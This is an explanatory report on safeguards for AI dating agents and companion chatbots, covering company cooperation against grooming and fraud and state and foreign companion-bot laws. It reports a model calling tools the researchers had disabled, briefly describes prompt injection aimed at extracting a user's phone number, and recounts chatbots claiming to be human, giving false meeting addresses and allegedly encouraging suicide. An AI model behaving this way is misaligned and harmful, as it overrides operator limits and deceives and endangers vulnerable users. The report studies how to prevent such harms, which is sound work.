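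The team first considered letting the model call the tools for these steps itself, but this proved unreliable. The model sometimes triggered a tool even when the researchers had explicitly disabled it. Newer models handle tools better than the 2025 models the team used, but a company that already knows which steps are risky has little reason to leave the decision to the model.

They also barred the AI from offering its own WhatsApp number, partly because it might invent a wrong one, and had it ask for the other person's instead. The AI didn't contact strangers first or chase people who stopped replying. A dating agent could follow those last two rules too, except that its user could approve a first message to someone new.

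WhatsApp is stricter about first contact. As Pitumpe and Rahmati describe it, businesses that use its messaging system can't start a conversation with someone who hasn't written to them before. WhatsApp's restrictions accounted for 141 of the researchers' 1,944 failed attempts to start a conversation. The rule works because the messaging system blocks the message regardless of how the business has instructed its AI.

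A matchmaking service with a WhatsApp business account would have to wait for people to write to it, which seems fair to people who have never heard of the service. But that rule applies only to business accounts. When a personal agent sends a message from its user's own account, the message arrives under the user's name, and WhatsApp may be unable to tell that the user didn't write it. The agent's maker therefore has to protect people from that kind of contact.

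### What approval, limits and logs cost

Approval steps take up the user's attention. Suppose a woman's agent is talking to three matches who each send 20 messages a day. A check after every ten messages would interrupt her six times a day, and after a week she might approve everything without reading it. The children in Ofcom's workshops expected people to start ignoring repeated warnings in the same way. A better system would require her approval only for the few steps that matter, and show her the exact text and recipient each time.

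Limits on data need similar care because a program that looks for phone numbers can miss one written out in words, a username, or a photo of a business card. It is safer to keep the user's number where the model can't read it and have the software insert it once she approves. This also protects her if a match tries to talk the agent into revealing the number, including by hiding instructions in his messages, which is known as prompt injection. An agent with full access to her email may still find the number in her signature, but one that can't read her email or contacts can't help with most other tasks that involve them.

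The agent should log what it sent, to whom, and which instruction or approval it was acting on. In an AFP report in The Star, David Krueger, an assistant professor at the University of Montreal, asked whether a misbehaving agent was badly designed or had a user who told it to misbehave. Without a log, that question may be impossible to answer. But a complete log would also include the match's messages, so the agent should delete those when they are no longer needed and keep only the record of its own actions.

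Both people need a way to withdraw. The user should be able to stop every pending message with one command, and the match should be able to tell the agent to leave him alone without explaining himself to her. Before the agent sends anything, it should tell her that deleting a message from her phone won't remove it from his.

### One phone number and one coffee

Anna, who is 34, has been talking to Tom on a dating app for five days. She wrote the messages herself. On Monday she tells her assistant, "Give Tom my number and find us a time for coffee this week."

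The user has named the person and what to send, so the assistant doesn't need to ask whether she is sure. It still needs to know which number to use, because the contact card lists one for work and one for home. It shows her the message it will send and briefly warns her about leaving the dating app and about any later talk of money.

The assistant also checks her calendar. She is free on Wednesday and Thursday evenings and all day Saturday, but Tom doesn't need the whole list, so the assistant suggests offering him Thursday at six or Saturday at eleven, at a busy café in the centre of town. It avoids a café exactly halfway between their homes, because Tom could use that to work out roughly where she lives.

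Anna picks her personal number and approves this message: "Hi Tom, this is Anna's AI assistant. She'd like you to have her number, and she'd love to meet for coffee. Would Thursday at six or Saturday at eleven suit you? You can answer me here or write to her directly." The software inserts the number and sends nothing else from her contact card. The log records the time, the recipient and her approval.

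Tom replies that Saturday is perfect and asks for Anna's address so that he can pick her up. He may just be trying to be polite. The assistant has permission to agree on a time, so it confirms Saturday at the café, but it doesn't send the address or invent an excuse for her. It tells Tom that it will pass on his question. It then tells Anna what he asked, without calling him dangerous, because nothing in his message justifies that. She decides to make her own way there.

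If Tom had said he would rather not talk to an assistant, the assistant would have stopped and left the rest to Anna. If he had given his own number, the assistant would have passed it to her for this meeting, without adding the number to another service or looking up his employer.

On Friday, Anna decides to cancel because she has a cold. The assistant shows her a short cancellation message, sends it once she approves, and removes the meeting from her calendar. It reminds her that Tom still has her number and offers to help her block him, but she declines because she would like to try again next week.

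Anna asks the assistant to suggest the following Saturday to Tom. It does, but he doesn't answer. By Tuesday there is still no reply in the app, so the assistant tells Anna. It doesn't look for him on Instagram or send a second invitation in her name. She can write to him again if she wants to.

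## Who can watch over a conversation after it has left

If Anna and Tom start texting, the dating app can no longer warn her about his messages, but her assistant can if she lets it read them. Most people have no such assistant, so their protection has to come from companies sharing what they know, software on the phone, or a report by one of the two people. With AI companions, the operator has every message wherever the user writes from, but the problem may be that nobody there is reading the important ones.

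### Warnings passed between companies

The Tech Coalition, an industry group against online child sexual abuse, launched a programme called Lantern in 2023 so that companies could warn each other. Suppose Roblox bans a man for grooming a girl, and in his last messages he asked her to continue on the chat service Discord. Roblox can share his account details through Lantern, label them as grooming and add a tag for Discord. Discord's investigators then check for a matching account. If there is one, they look into it and take action only if they find that it broke Discord's own rules.

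The Tech Coalition's *Lantern transparency report 2025* describes a case in which Twitch, a live-streaming service, shared details of a user it had already reported. Meta used those details to find the Facebook account of a man who appeared to be coercing boys into making sexual images. Police arrested the man, who seemed to be head coach at a British children's football academy and had also posed as a teenage girl on Instagram.

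By the end of 2025, 31 companies had joined Lantern, including three financial institutions. They shared 983,602 signals that year, mostly web addresses and digital fingerprints of images and videos. Only 2,375 signals concerned grooming, and only 6,941 contained account information, the most useful kind for finding someone who has moved to another app.

Companies reported acting against about 31,500 accounts in 2025 because of Lantern. The Tech Coalition's *Lantern Transparency Report 2024* gives a figure of 102,082 for 2024, even though fewer companies reported results that year. Reporting is voluntary, and the Tech Coalition says yearly changes partly reflect how companies process signals and count outcomes, so the fall doesn't show that Lantern is getting worse. Neither total shows how many children Lantern protected or how many of the accounts belonged to innocent people.

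Requiring each company to find its own evidence prevents one company's mistake from making someone lose all their accounts. The rule is hard to apply on an encrypted messenger, where staff can't read the chat and may find nothing even if the user is guilty. BSR, a consultancy that assessed Lantern's effects on human rights, warned that legal pressure might lead companies to act on signals automatically. It also recommended exploring outside audits and access for researchers.

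Lantern covers only child sexual exploitation, so a dating app can't use it to report a romance-baiter. Match Group, Meta, the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase and others formed the Tech Against Scams Coalition in 2024 to cooperate against fraud. Sharing the names of suspected fraudsters with banks could stop payments, but an honest person wrongly banned from a dating app might then lose a bank account too.

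### Telling the people he wrote to

After a woman has left its platform, a dating company can still help her without reading any more of her messages. When it bans a man for fraud, it can email everyone who exchanged messages with him there, including a woman who moved to WhatsApp with him weeks ago. Vermont requires dating services to do this, normally within 24 hours. The notice must identify the banned profile, give the reason for the ban and advise people never to send money to another member.

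The notice comes only if the company bans him, which may not happen until another victim complains. The company also needs a record of whom he wrote to, so an app that erases all contact after an unmatch couldn't send the notice. The man may tell her that the ban was a mistake, and occasionally that will be true. An email from a dating app could also out a gay man whose family can see his inbox, so users should be able to choose where such notices go.

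### Contact patterns and reports

A messaging company that can't read chats can still see who contacts whom, because it has to deliver the messages. Its software can flag a three-day-old account that has written to 200 strangers, 15 of whom have blocked it, or an adult whose new contacts are mostly teenagers he shares no friends with. The company can then limit how many new people the account may contact, or have staff check its profile picture and any earlier reports.

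This works best during the hook, when a syndicate messages large numbers of people. It works badly once a scammer is writing to one woman every evening, because the two of them look like a couple. Similarly, a groomer who has moved a single child over from a game may look like the child's uncle.

Contact patterns are also private. Knowing whom someone writes to at one in the morning may be enough to reveal an affair or a journalist's source. A company could intrude less by keeping only counts of new contacts and blocks, and deleting those counts after a few weeks.

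User reports reveal content only when someone in the conversation decides to share it. A company can check that a reported message is genuine without having read it before, using message franking, which Facebook introduced for encrypted chats in 2016. The sender's app computes a code from the message and a secret key, and puts the key inside the encrypted message. Facebook's server stamps the code as it passes through. If the recipient reports the message, her app sends Facebook the text and the key. Facebook then recomputes the code, which would be different if the message had been altered, and checks its stamp.

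In a 2022 survey by Riana Pfefferkorn, then at Stanford, online services rated automated scanning most useful against child abuse images, but preferred user reports for most other kinds of abuse. Reports do little for someone who doesn't yet suspect anything, and a child may be too ashamed to make one. WhatsApp could make reports more useful by letting people attach older messages, not just the last five. A woman could then include the messages in which her match first offered to teach her to invest.

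### Software on the phone

A phone has to decrypt a message to display it, so software on the phone can check it. How intrusive this is depends mainly on who learns the result.

Some tools check messages on the user's own phone and alert only the user. Apple's Communication Safety blurs photos that appear to contain nudity on a child's phone and offers advice, without notifying Apple. Google's scam detection for its Messages app, launched in 2025, checks messages on the phone for signs of fraud and shows a warning. At launch it covered only ordinary texts from numbers outside the user's contacts, not WhatsApp messages. A woman who saved her match's number as they grew closer would have lost the protection.

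NSPCC's *Tools to combat online harms* (2025) supports using tools of this kind in encrypted chats, including prompts that discourage children from sharing personal details. PUBLIC, a firm that advises public bodies on technology, did the research for the charity by reviewing the literature and holding interviews and workshops with 25 experts. The report also proposes a shared collection of groomers' typical language and behaviour, which companies could use to train software that warns users when a message seems unsafe. The experts consider on-device tools particularly effective, but the study didn't test whether they reduce abuse.

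Software on the phone could also report what it finds to the company, which is the most disputed option. In 2021, Apple announced that iPhones would compare photos being uploaded to iCloud with digital fingerprints of known abuse images. Staff would review accounts with enough matches and report confirmed cases. Apple dropped the plan the following year after protests.

*Bugs in Our Pockets* (2021), by Hal Abelson, Ross Anderson and twelve other security researchers, argues against such scanning. Users can't check what the software is looking for, so a government could secretly order a company to add political material to the list. Criminals can study the software on their own phones and alter an image until it no longer matches. They might also craft harmless pictures that do match to incriminate somebody. The Electronic Frontier Foundation argued that even a narrow, carefully designed system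 would be a backdoor into private communication.

Mistakes in monitoring can be serious too. In 2021, a father in San Francisco photographed his toddler's swollen groin for a doctor, and Google's software flagged the picture. The New York Times reported that Google refused to restore his account even after the police cleared him.

Supporters of scanning reply that engineers can limit these dangers. Apple's plan would have used only fingerprints supplied by child-safety organisations in at least two countries, so no single government could add to the list. Ian Levy and Crispin Robinson, of the British intelligence agency GCHQ, argued in 2022 that companies could safely scan content on people's devices in many situations. Child-protection groups add that children have privacy too, and that a child loses it again each time someone shares a picture of their abuse.

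This reply is stronger for known images than for grooming. Fingerprints rarely match by accident, but software has to interpret a conversation to detect grooming, and even the best method in An and colleagues' test would raise many false alarms on a busy service. A false alarm that shows a child a warning takes a few seconds of her time, but one that sends her messages to the police could do her family great harm. For now, it makes sense for grooming detectors in encrypted apps to alert the child and let her decide whether to report. That will fail some children, because a groomer can persuade a child to ignore the alert.

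### What companies promised in Britain

In March 2026, Ofcom wrote to six of the services most popular with children and demanded, among other things, that they stop adult strangers from contacting children. Ofcom's *tech firms' responses to our call for action to protect children* (2026) records what the services agreed to.

- Snap accepted all of Ofcom's grooming measures. It promised to stop suggesting children and adult strangers to each other as contacts, and to check the ages of its British users over the summer.
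- Meta said it would use AI to detect likely sexualised conversations between adults and teenagers in Instagram's direct messages, and report offenders to NCMEC. It had not agreed to Ofcom's measure on contact suggestions.
- Roblox already limited children to chatting with people of a similar age, apart from trusted friends. It agreed to let parents switch off direct chat entirely for under-16s.
- TikTok and YouTube described measures they already had. Ofcom had not made either a priority for grooming.

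Most of these measures keep strangers from meeting children on the service itself. They may do less when a girl adds a man on Snapchat herself, using a username he gave her in a game. Meta's AI could still detect him from their conversation if they moved to Instagram, but not if they moved to WhatsApp. Ofcom didn't write to WhatsApp, although British police forces name it in as many grooming offences as Facebook and Instagram combined.

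### Thirty-eight flags

A companion's operator can notice a user in danger without breaking any encryption. According to *Our Bond Is the Only Thing That's Real* (Chow, 2026), the Gavalas family's lawsuit alleges that Google's systems raised 38 "sensitive query" flags on messages about self-harm and violence, none of which led Google to restrict the account or intervene. The Miami Herald reports that the flags came within five weeks, and that the account stayed open even after Jonathan Gavalas uploaded photos of knives and a video of himself crying.

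The claim that nobody reviewed the flags is less certain. IBTimes UK's *Lawsuit Claims Google Gemini Chatbot Urged Florida Man to End His Life* attributes it to the complaint, but Fortune (2026) quotes a narrower passage, that "no human ever intervened", and someone could have read the messages and done nothing. According to another Fortune (2026) report, the family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, said it was unclear whether the most alarming conversations ever reached Google's human reviewers.

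The quoted passage also alleges that Gemini triggered "no self-harm detection", which seems to conflict with the flags for self-harm. Both claims could be true if the flags only labelled messages, without prompting any further response from the system. Google's *Our statement on the Gavalas lawsuit* mentions the hotline referrals but neither the flags nor any human review. Google's internal records should show what set off each flag and whether anyone opened the case.

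Since the lawsuit, Google has added a one-click route to crisis support that stays on screen for the rest of a conversation, CTV News reports. That makes support easier to reach, but the user still has to want help. Gavalas allegedly believed that his death would unite him with Gemini, which would have given him little reason to call a hotline.

Human review doesn't guarantee protection either. In June 2025, OpenAI banned Jesse Van Rootselaar's account for furthering violence. It considered alerting Canadian police but did not. Van Rootselaar opened a second account and killed eight people in British Columbia in February 2026.

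Reviewing every flag would also take a lot of people. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users, more than a million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. If a reviewer spent ten minutes on each person, OpenAI would need about 4,200 full-time reviewers. An operator therefore has to decide whom to help first, and an account with 38 flags in five weeks should be among the first.

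### Alerts to a parent or a friend

An operator can also alert someone who knows the user. ChatGPT lets adults choose a trusted contact, who has to accept the invitation. OpenAI's *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT* says an alert is sent only if automated systems and trained reviewers detect talk of suicide that suggests a serious safety concern. ChatGPT first tells the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways for her to reach out to them herself. OpenAI aims to finish the human review in under an hour, according to SecurityBrief Asia. The contact learns that self-harm came up and that they should check in, but doesn't receive the chat.

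OpenAI's alerts for parents, introduced in 2025, work in much the same way. The parent and teenager first link their accounts. If the software detects possible acute distress, a small team reviews the case and may contact the parent by email, text or phone notification, but does not send a transcript.

A trusted contact would probably not have saved Thongbue Wongbandue, because he was planning a visit, not talking about suicide. An operator could let users choose other triggers in advance, such as "Tell my daughter if I plan to travel to meet someone from this app." But a user could still remove the contact. Gavalas might have removed his father, because Gemini allegedly told him that his father was a foreign agent.

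An alert apparently helped a 13-year-old girl in North Carolina, whose family sued Google in November 2026, alleging that Gemini helped her plan her suicide and hide her distress. Bot Mutiny's *Parents Sue Google Over Gemini on School Chromebook* (2026) reports that her school's monitoring software flagged a document titled "Funeral", which let staff step in. She had started the document more than a month earlier. EdTech Law Center's *Emma v. Google* (2026), her lawyers' summary, says that Google's products sent no alert to her school or parents. No court has tested these claims.

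School monitoring software watches every pupil, and its alerts may go to the wrong adult. In a 2022 survey by the Center for Democracy and Technology, nearly three in ten LGBTQ+ students said that school monitoring had outed them or someone they knew. Apple planned to tell parents when a child under 13 viewed or sent a nude photo, but dropped the idea after critics warned that it could endanger children with abusive parents. A teenager who fears one parent should be able to choose another adult to receive the alerts, such as an aunt or a school counsellor.

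Nobody seems to have published a study of whether alerts to parents or trusted contacts prevent suicide attempts. The alerts might also lead some users to stop telling ChatGPT how they feel. An expert quoted in KQED's *Google Updates Suicide, Self-Harm Safeguards in Gemini as AI Lawsuits Mount* asked who makes the decision when a crisis appears, and how. Operators could answer both questions now by publishing their criteria and their reviewers' qualifications.

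### What would justify the intrusion

Giving a company access to conversations it can't currently read reduces the privacy of everyone who uses that channel, nearly all of them innocent. When a companion's operator already has the messages but nobody looks at them, more protection mostly means hiring reviewers to read a small number of alarming chats. That is still an intrusion, since people tell companions things they would tell nobody else, but it affects far fewer people. It makes sense to fix this failure first, because a company that ignores warnings in chats it can already read has a weak case for access to encrypted ones.

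Evaluations of a mechanism should measure harm rather than activity. For Lantern, independent auditors could randomly sample the accounts that companies acted against and check how many decisions were right and whether the offender was still in contact with a child. A dating company could introduce fraud notices in some regions before others and compare how much money people lost after it banned the scammer. It should also check whether the notices exposed anyone.

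OpenAI could test trusted contacts by inviting a random group of users to name one several months before it invited the rest. Independent researchers could then compare suicide attempts and hospital visits in the two groups, and check whether people had become less open with ChatGPT. They would need very many users, because few would accept the invitation and fewer still would reach a crisis.

Scanning that reports a child's private messages to company staff should have to prevent clearly more abuse than a warning that only the child sees, because the warning intrudes much less on her privacy. Researchers could test both on accounts whose users and parents had agreed to take part, with an outside body controlling what the software looks for. If reporting prevented no more abuse than the warning, the company should stop sending children's messages to its staff.

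## Whether the law should ban particular outputs or require safeguards

Companies adopted many of these protections voluntarily, so they can drop them. Lawmakers can make protections compulsory by banning particular outputs, such as a chatbot telling a child that it is human. They can also require a process in which the operator looks for risks, takes reasonable steps to reduce them and lets someone check the work. This process can cover dangers that the drafters of a ban did not think of, but an operator can complete every step and still have a chatbot that gives out false addresses.

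### Twelve state laws

By September 2026, twelve American states had passed laws on companion chatbots (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026, *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers*). All twelve require operators to tell users they are talking to an AI and to have a protocol for responding when someone mentions suicide. The laws in New York, California and Hawaii were already in effect, and the other nine start in 2027.

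A notice that a chatbot is not human does little good if the chatbot then contradicts it. New York's 2025 companion law requires a reminder at the start of each session and at least every three hours, according to AGG's *Nationwide Wave Ahead?*. Washington State Legislature's *ESHB 2225* goes further by requiring operators to take reasonable measures to stop companions from claiming to be human, even when a user asks, and from producing anything else that conflicts with the notice. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) describes the same duty in the enacted law. This duty covers users of any age, whereas several other states have such a rule only for minors.

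Washington's rule combines the two approaches. It names a forbidden output, but an operator complies by taking reasonable measures, even if they occasionally fail.

Connecticut is much stricter about minors. As Tobey and colleagues explain, an operator may not offer a minor a companion if it is reasonably foreseeable that the product "is capable of" certain harmful interactions. The test is what the companion could do, however hard the operator tried to prevent it. The harmful interactions include romance, encouraging violence and encouraging isolation from family or friends, according to *SB 5 in Five* from the Future of Privacy Forum, a non-profit that studies data protection.

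Nobody can guarantee that a language model will never produce a particular output. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) therefore argues that Connecticut's law may amount to a ban on chatbots for under-18s. Operators are not liable under the child-specific rules if they "reasonably determined" that the user was an adult. Otherwise the attorney general, users or their parents can sue them.

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a similar bill, the California Legislature's *AB 1064*, in 2025. In his veto message, he called the interactions the bill targeted abhorrent but said he wanted to protect children without effectively banning the technology. He promised to work on another bill and signed SB 1119 a year later.

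### New York's list and California's process

New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) bans operators from providing twelve kinds of "unsafe" chatbot feature to under-18s. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 28 October 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. A chatbot may not suggest that it is human or feels emotions, claim a personal relationship with the user, flatter them, or promote self-harm. It also may not encourage children to keep their conversations secret, isolate themselves, or avoid seeking help from a suitable adult.

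A feature breaks the law if it does any of this "at any point" in an interaction. The law covers general chatbots as well as companions, with exceptions for tools such as customer service bots that can't talk about anything else. The attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation and ask a court to order the destruction of unlawfully obtained data and any algorithm trained on it.

California's SB 1119, signed on 10 September 2026, also lists things a companion shouldn't do with a child, such as claiming to be human, expressing romantic interest or encouraging the child to hide their usage. But operators only have to take "reasonable measures" to prevent them. The law's text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), adds a process around that list:

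- From July 2027, an operator must assess the risks to children before releasing a new or substantially changed companion, and document what it did to reduce them.
- By default, a child's companion sends no push notifications and keeps no lasting memory of conversations, with a limited exception on memory for those aged 16 and 17. The child can use it for an hour at a time and two hours a day.
- Independent auditors must check compliance by the start of 2029 and every two years after that. The operator publishes a summary, but the full report given to the attorney general is confidential.

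Until 2032, operators with annual revenue under $500 million don't need an audit. That probably exempts most companies that make only AI companions, since even for Character.AI's platform, the winning bid was far below that sum.

Prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one. Families can also sue if a child suffers actual harm.

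SB 1119 also deletes the 2025 California law's duties towards known minors, including the reminder every three hours. The deletion has no delayed start date, so it would normally take effect in January, but the replacement duties begin in July. The text therefore appears to leave six months without either set of duties.

### The invitation to New York

Neither S9051B nor SB 1119 mentions invitations to meet, exchanges of contact details or moves to another channel. Tobey and colleagues identify four main themes in the twelve state laws: disclosure, protection of minors, crisis protocols and claims to professional expertise. None is about meetings, though an individual law could contain a clause on them.

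So only general clauses in these two laws could cover the chat in which a Meta persona told Thongbue Wongbandue it was real and gave him an address. He lived in New Jersey, which isn't one of the twelve states. The address was in New York, but S9051B doesn't apply when the user is physically outside the state. The table assumes he had lived in each state with its law in force, and that the persona counted as a companion there.

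| Law | The claim "I'm REAL" | The street address |
|---|---|---|
| Washington | Covered at any age | Probably covered, since it conflicts with the AI notice |
| New York's S9051B | Covered unless Meta had properly checked that he was an adult | Covered only as a sign that the chatbot is a person, with the same exception |
| California's SB 1119 | Covered only if Meta gave every user the child protections | Covered only as part of a claim to be human, with the same condition |
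| Connecticut's ban for minors | Not covered | Not covered |

New York's restrictions cover some adults because an operator may lift them only after checking a user's age by an approved method. But an age check can't identify an adult who believes a chatbot's invitation. Once Meta had established that Wongbandue was an adult, the restrictions would no longer have applied to him, even though he was confused and had told the chatbot so.

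California's 2025 disclosure rule also protects adults, but only where a reasonable person would be misled. Morgan Lewis' *Washington and Oregon Regulate AI Companions* (2026) contrasts this condition with Washington's requirement to disclose in every case. Meta's notice soon scrolled out of sight, so a California court might have had to decide whether the notice was conspicuous enough.

Washington's law would have covered Wongbandue's chat, but probably not the chats behind Micky Small's trips, because promising her a meeting with an invented soulmate is not a claim that ChatGPT itself is human.

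New York might not cover the same kind of promise when it is made to a child. Suppose a companion tells a 14-year-old, "I'm an AI, but my friend Leo will meet you at the station." That is dangerous, but it doesn't clearly match any of the twelve features. California's broader duty should cover it, because it requires operators to assess and reduce any foreseeable physical harm to children. That protection still depends on the operator anticipating this kind of promise before a child acts on it.

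Both laws also leave gaps when a conversation moves to another channel. California's law turns off push notifications for children, but a companion's text message may not count as one. Both states' secrecy rules should apply if a companion suggests WhatsApp so that a child's parents won't see the chat, but New York's covers only secrecy about conversations with the AI. An assistant that gave an 11-year-old's username to a man she had met in a game would apparently break none of New York's twelve prohibitions.

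Lawmakers could narrowly ban false invitations to users of all ages. The law would prohibit a chatbot from inviting a user to a real place to meet it or someone it had invented, and from presenting contact details as its own unless they reached it. It would still allow invitations to fictional places, such as a lighthouse on an invented island. This ban would be easier to enforce than a ban on flattery, because an investigator can check whether the address exists and whether anyone would be there.

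### Duties on platforms where people meet

Rules for conversations between humans mostly require safeguards, and they don't forbid people to suggest another app.

Britain's Online Safety Act takes this approach to grooming. Ofcom's codes, in force since March 2025, recommend that services with a substantial grooming risk keep children out of contact suggestions, stop strangers from messaging them directly and hide their location by default. A service that follows the codes counts as meeting the duties they cover, but it may use other measures if it can justify them. Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. This gives Ofcom more leverage than it would have by asking for voluntary commitments, but the codes don't require a warning when a stranger suggests moving the conversation to Snapchat.

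The Romance Scam Prevention Act, a bill introduced in the US Senate in March 2025, would create a national version of Vermont's duty to notify people who wrote to a banned dating account.

Australia has a voluntary industry code for dating services, which took effect in October 2024 and became enforceable in April 2025. Companies that sign it agree to detect harm, act against abusive users, offer clear ways to report them and publish transparency reports. Scammers could still use a service that hasn't signed.

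### Deception rules in Europe and China

The EU's AI Act comes closer to covering Wongbandue's case because some of its bans protect adults. Since February 2025, it has prohibited AI systems that use purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's decisions in ways likely to cause significant harm. It also bans exploiting vulnerabilities due to age or disability. A lawyer could argue that a flirtatious persona with an authenticity tick falls under both bans. Meta could reply that it never intended to send anyone to New York, and a court would have to decide whether the deception was purposeful.

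China's internet regulator proposed more specific rules for humanlike AI in December 2025. They would ban false promises that seriously affect a user's behaviour, which could include a promise to be waiting at an address. They would also bar services from imitating an elderly user's relatives and require operators to help older users name an emergency contact. The rule about relatives might not have covered Wongbandue's chatbot, which played a sister he didn't have.

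### Vague terms

Companies object that they can't tell from New York's list what they may do. CCIA's *Veto Request on NY S 9051 A 10379* (2026), a letter from a technology trade association, warned that a ban on simulating companionship could affect AI tutors and language apps. It also argued that the protections should stop at age 13, the cutoff in a federal children's privacy law, and that strict rules might push teenagers to unregulated foreign companions.

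The letter quotes an earlier version of the bill. The final text lets the attorney general define the category of simulated companionship by regulation, which partly addresses the complaint. But the final law also bans flattery outright, while the earlier version covered it only when a chatbot put it ahead of the user's safety.

Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told the Associated Press that it is unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins" (ABC News, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, 2026). One of her organisation's examples is a chatbot that says it is proud of a child for confiding in it, words that might count as either kind support or illegal flattery (Brinsa, *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care*, 2026). The organisation also doubts whether one unexpected message would make an operator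 liable.

Supporters think the danger justifies broad wording. James Steyer founded Common Sense Media, which helped develop the bill. He accused AI companies of "reckless endangerment of our children" (Yanes, 2026, *New law signed by Hochul bans AI chatbots pretending to be human*). Regulations could also clarify the terms before many cases reach court.

Washington's softer rule, which requires reasonable measures, drew the same complaint. *Washington's companion chatbot bill leaves important details open-ended* (2026), from the libertarian think tank Reason Foundation, said the bill would make compliance "a guessing game". The reasonable-measures standard protects an operator that made an honest effort, but it doesn't make a vague term clearer.

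In *California Made Chatbot Safety Auditable* (2026), the consultant Markus Brinsa argues that operators can't prevent emotional dependence by filtering phrases, because dependence can build up over a hundred messages that all look harmless. A process that examines whole conversations suits that problem better than a ban on single outputs. A false address is different, because one message can be enough to make someone travel.

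### Free speech

Brinsa reports that Tech:NYC, an industry group whose members include Google and Meta, says New York's vague wording raises First Amendment concerns. American courts are suspicious of laws that restrict speech because of its content, even when they aim to protect children. In 2011, for example, the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling violent video games to minors. New York's ban on chatbots sharing "personal opinions" with a 17-year-old could face a similar challenge.

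Courts haven't settled whether a chatbot's output counts as protected speech. In May 2025, the judge in Megan Garcia's case against Character.AI was not prepared to hold that it does at that early stage. Even if it does, governments have more freedom to require factual notices and punish commercial deception than to restrict opinions. A companion that gives a customer a false address makes a false claim about what the product can do, so a narrow ban on such claims should be easier to defend than a ban on opinions, as long as it leaves room for fiction.

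### Losing useful memory

S9051B stops a chatbot from using what a child told it about their health or personal life more than twelve hours earlier, or in any previous session. Brinsa describes an example from the Future of Privacy Forum in which a child mentions a peanut allergy and asks the next day about a chocolate bar containing peanuts. The chatbot might not be allowed to use the earlier conversation to warn the child.

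The same problem could arise when a child asks to visit a companion. If a boy said on Monday that he wanted to die, his asking on Tuesday, "Can I come and see you?" would be much more worrying. Read literally, New York's law would bar the companion from using what he said on Monday. The clause limits how a chatbot uses the information but doesn't clearly require the company to delete it, although LaCasse, in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*, quotes Hochul presenting the restriction as a benefit because chatbots will no longer keep sensitive information about a minor's health.

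California avoids much of this problem because its definition of lasting memory excludes information needed for a child's safety. New York could add the same exception and still stop companions from using a child's secrets to deepen an attachment.

### Age checks for everyone

To protect children, an operator has to know which users are adults. The Business Council's *AI Chatbot Features Unsafe for Minors* (2026) criticised the age-verification requirement in an earlier version of New York's bill. Under the final law, an adult who wants a romance with a companion must pass an age check or accept the version for children. This could deter people who don't want to prove their identity to a company that stores their sexual fantasies.

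New York requires operators to offer at least one age-check method that either needs no government ID or keeps the user anonymous to the operator, and they must normally delete the information after the check. California lets operators use age signals from the phone's operating system or app store, or avoid checks by giving everyone the child protections. Both approaches reduce the loss of privacy, but a teenager using a parent's phone may still pass as an adult.

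If the law banned companions from making false invitations to users of any age, operators wouldn't need age checks to comply. Adults would lose nothing worth protecting if operators stopped companions from sending them to a stranger's flat.

### A fair test of the two approaches

Neither approach has an enforcement record yet, because S9051B and SB 1119's main duties take effect in 2027. ABC News reports that in October 2026, attorneys general from eight states sued OpenAI under general consumer protection laws, alleging that ChatGPT hurt children and deceived adults. If the states win on the claims about adults, existing law may already cover some false invitations, though only after someone has been misled.

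To learn which approach works better, independent testers could set up accounts as children and adults in New York, California and a state with no companion law. They would ask each chatbot whether it was real and whether they could visit it, including late in long conversations, and check any address it gave. If a chatbot made a false invitation in one of every 1,000 conversations, testers would need about 3,000 conversations for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. A count of fines wouldn't answer the question, because a high number could mean either frequent violations or an active attorney general.

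Testers should also measure each law's drawbacks for users by recording how often chatbots refuse harmless stories, forget an allergy or block an adult who can't pass an age check. In California, they could compare their results with the audits, since an audit provides little protection if it approves a chatbot that regularly invites children to real addresses.

Researchers could usefully compare the two states in the first half of 2027, when New York's bans will be in force but most of California's new duties will not yet apply. Companies may spoil the comparison by using one set of rules across the country, so researchers would need to know when and where each operator changed its chatbot. They should start testing before 1 January, or they will have no record of how the chatbots behaved before New York's law took effect.
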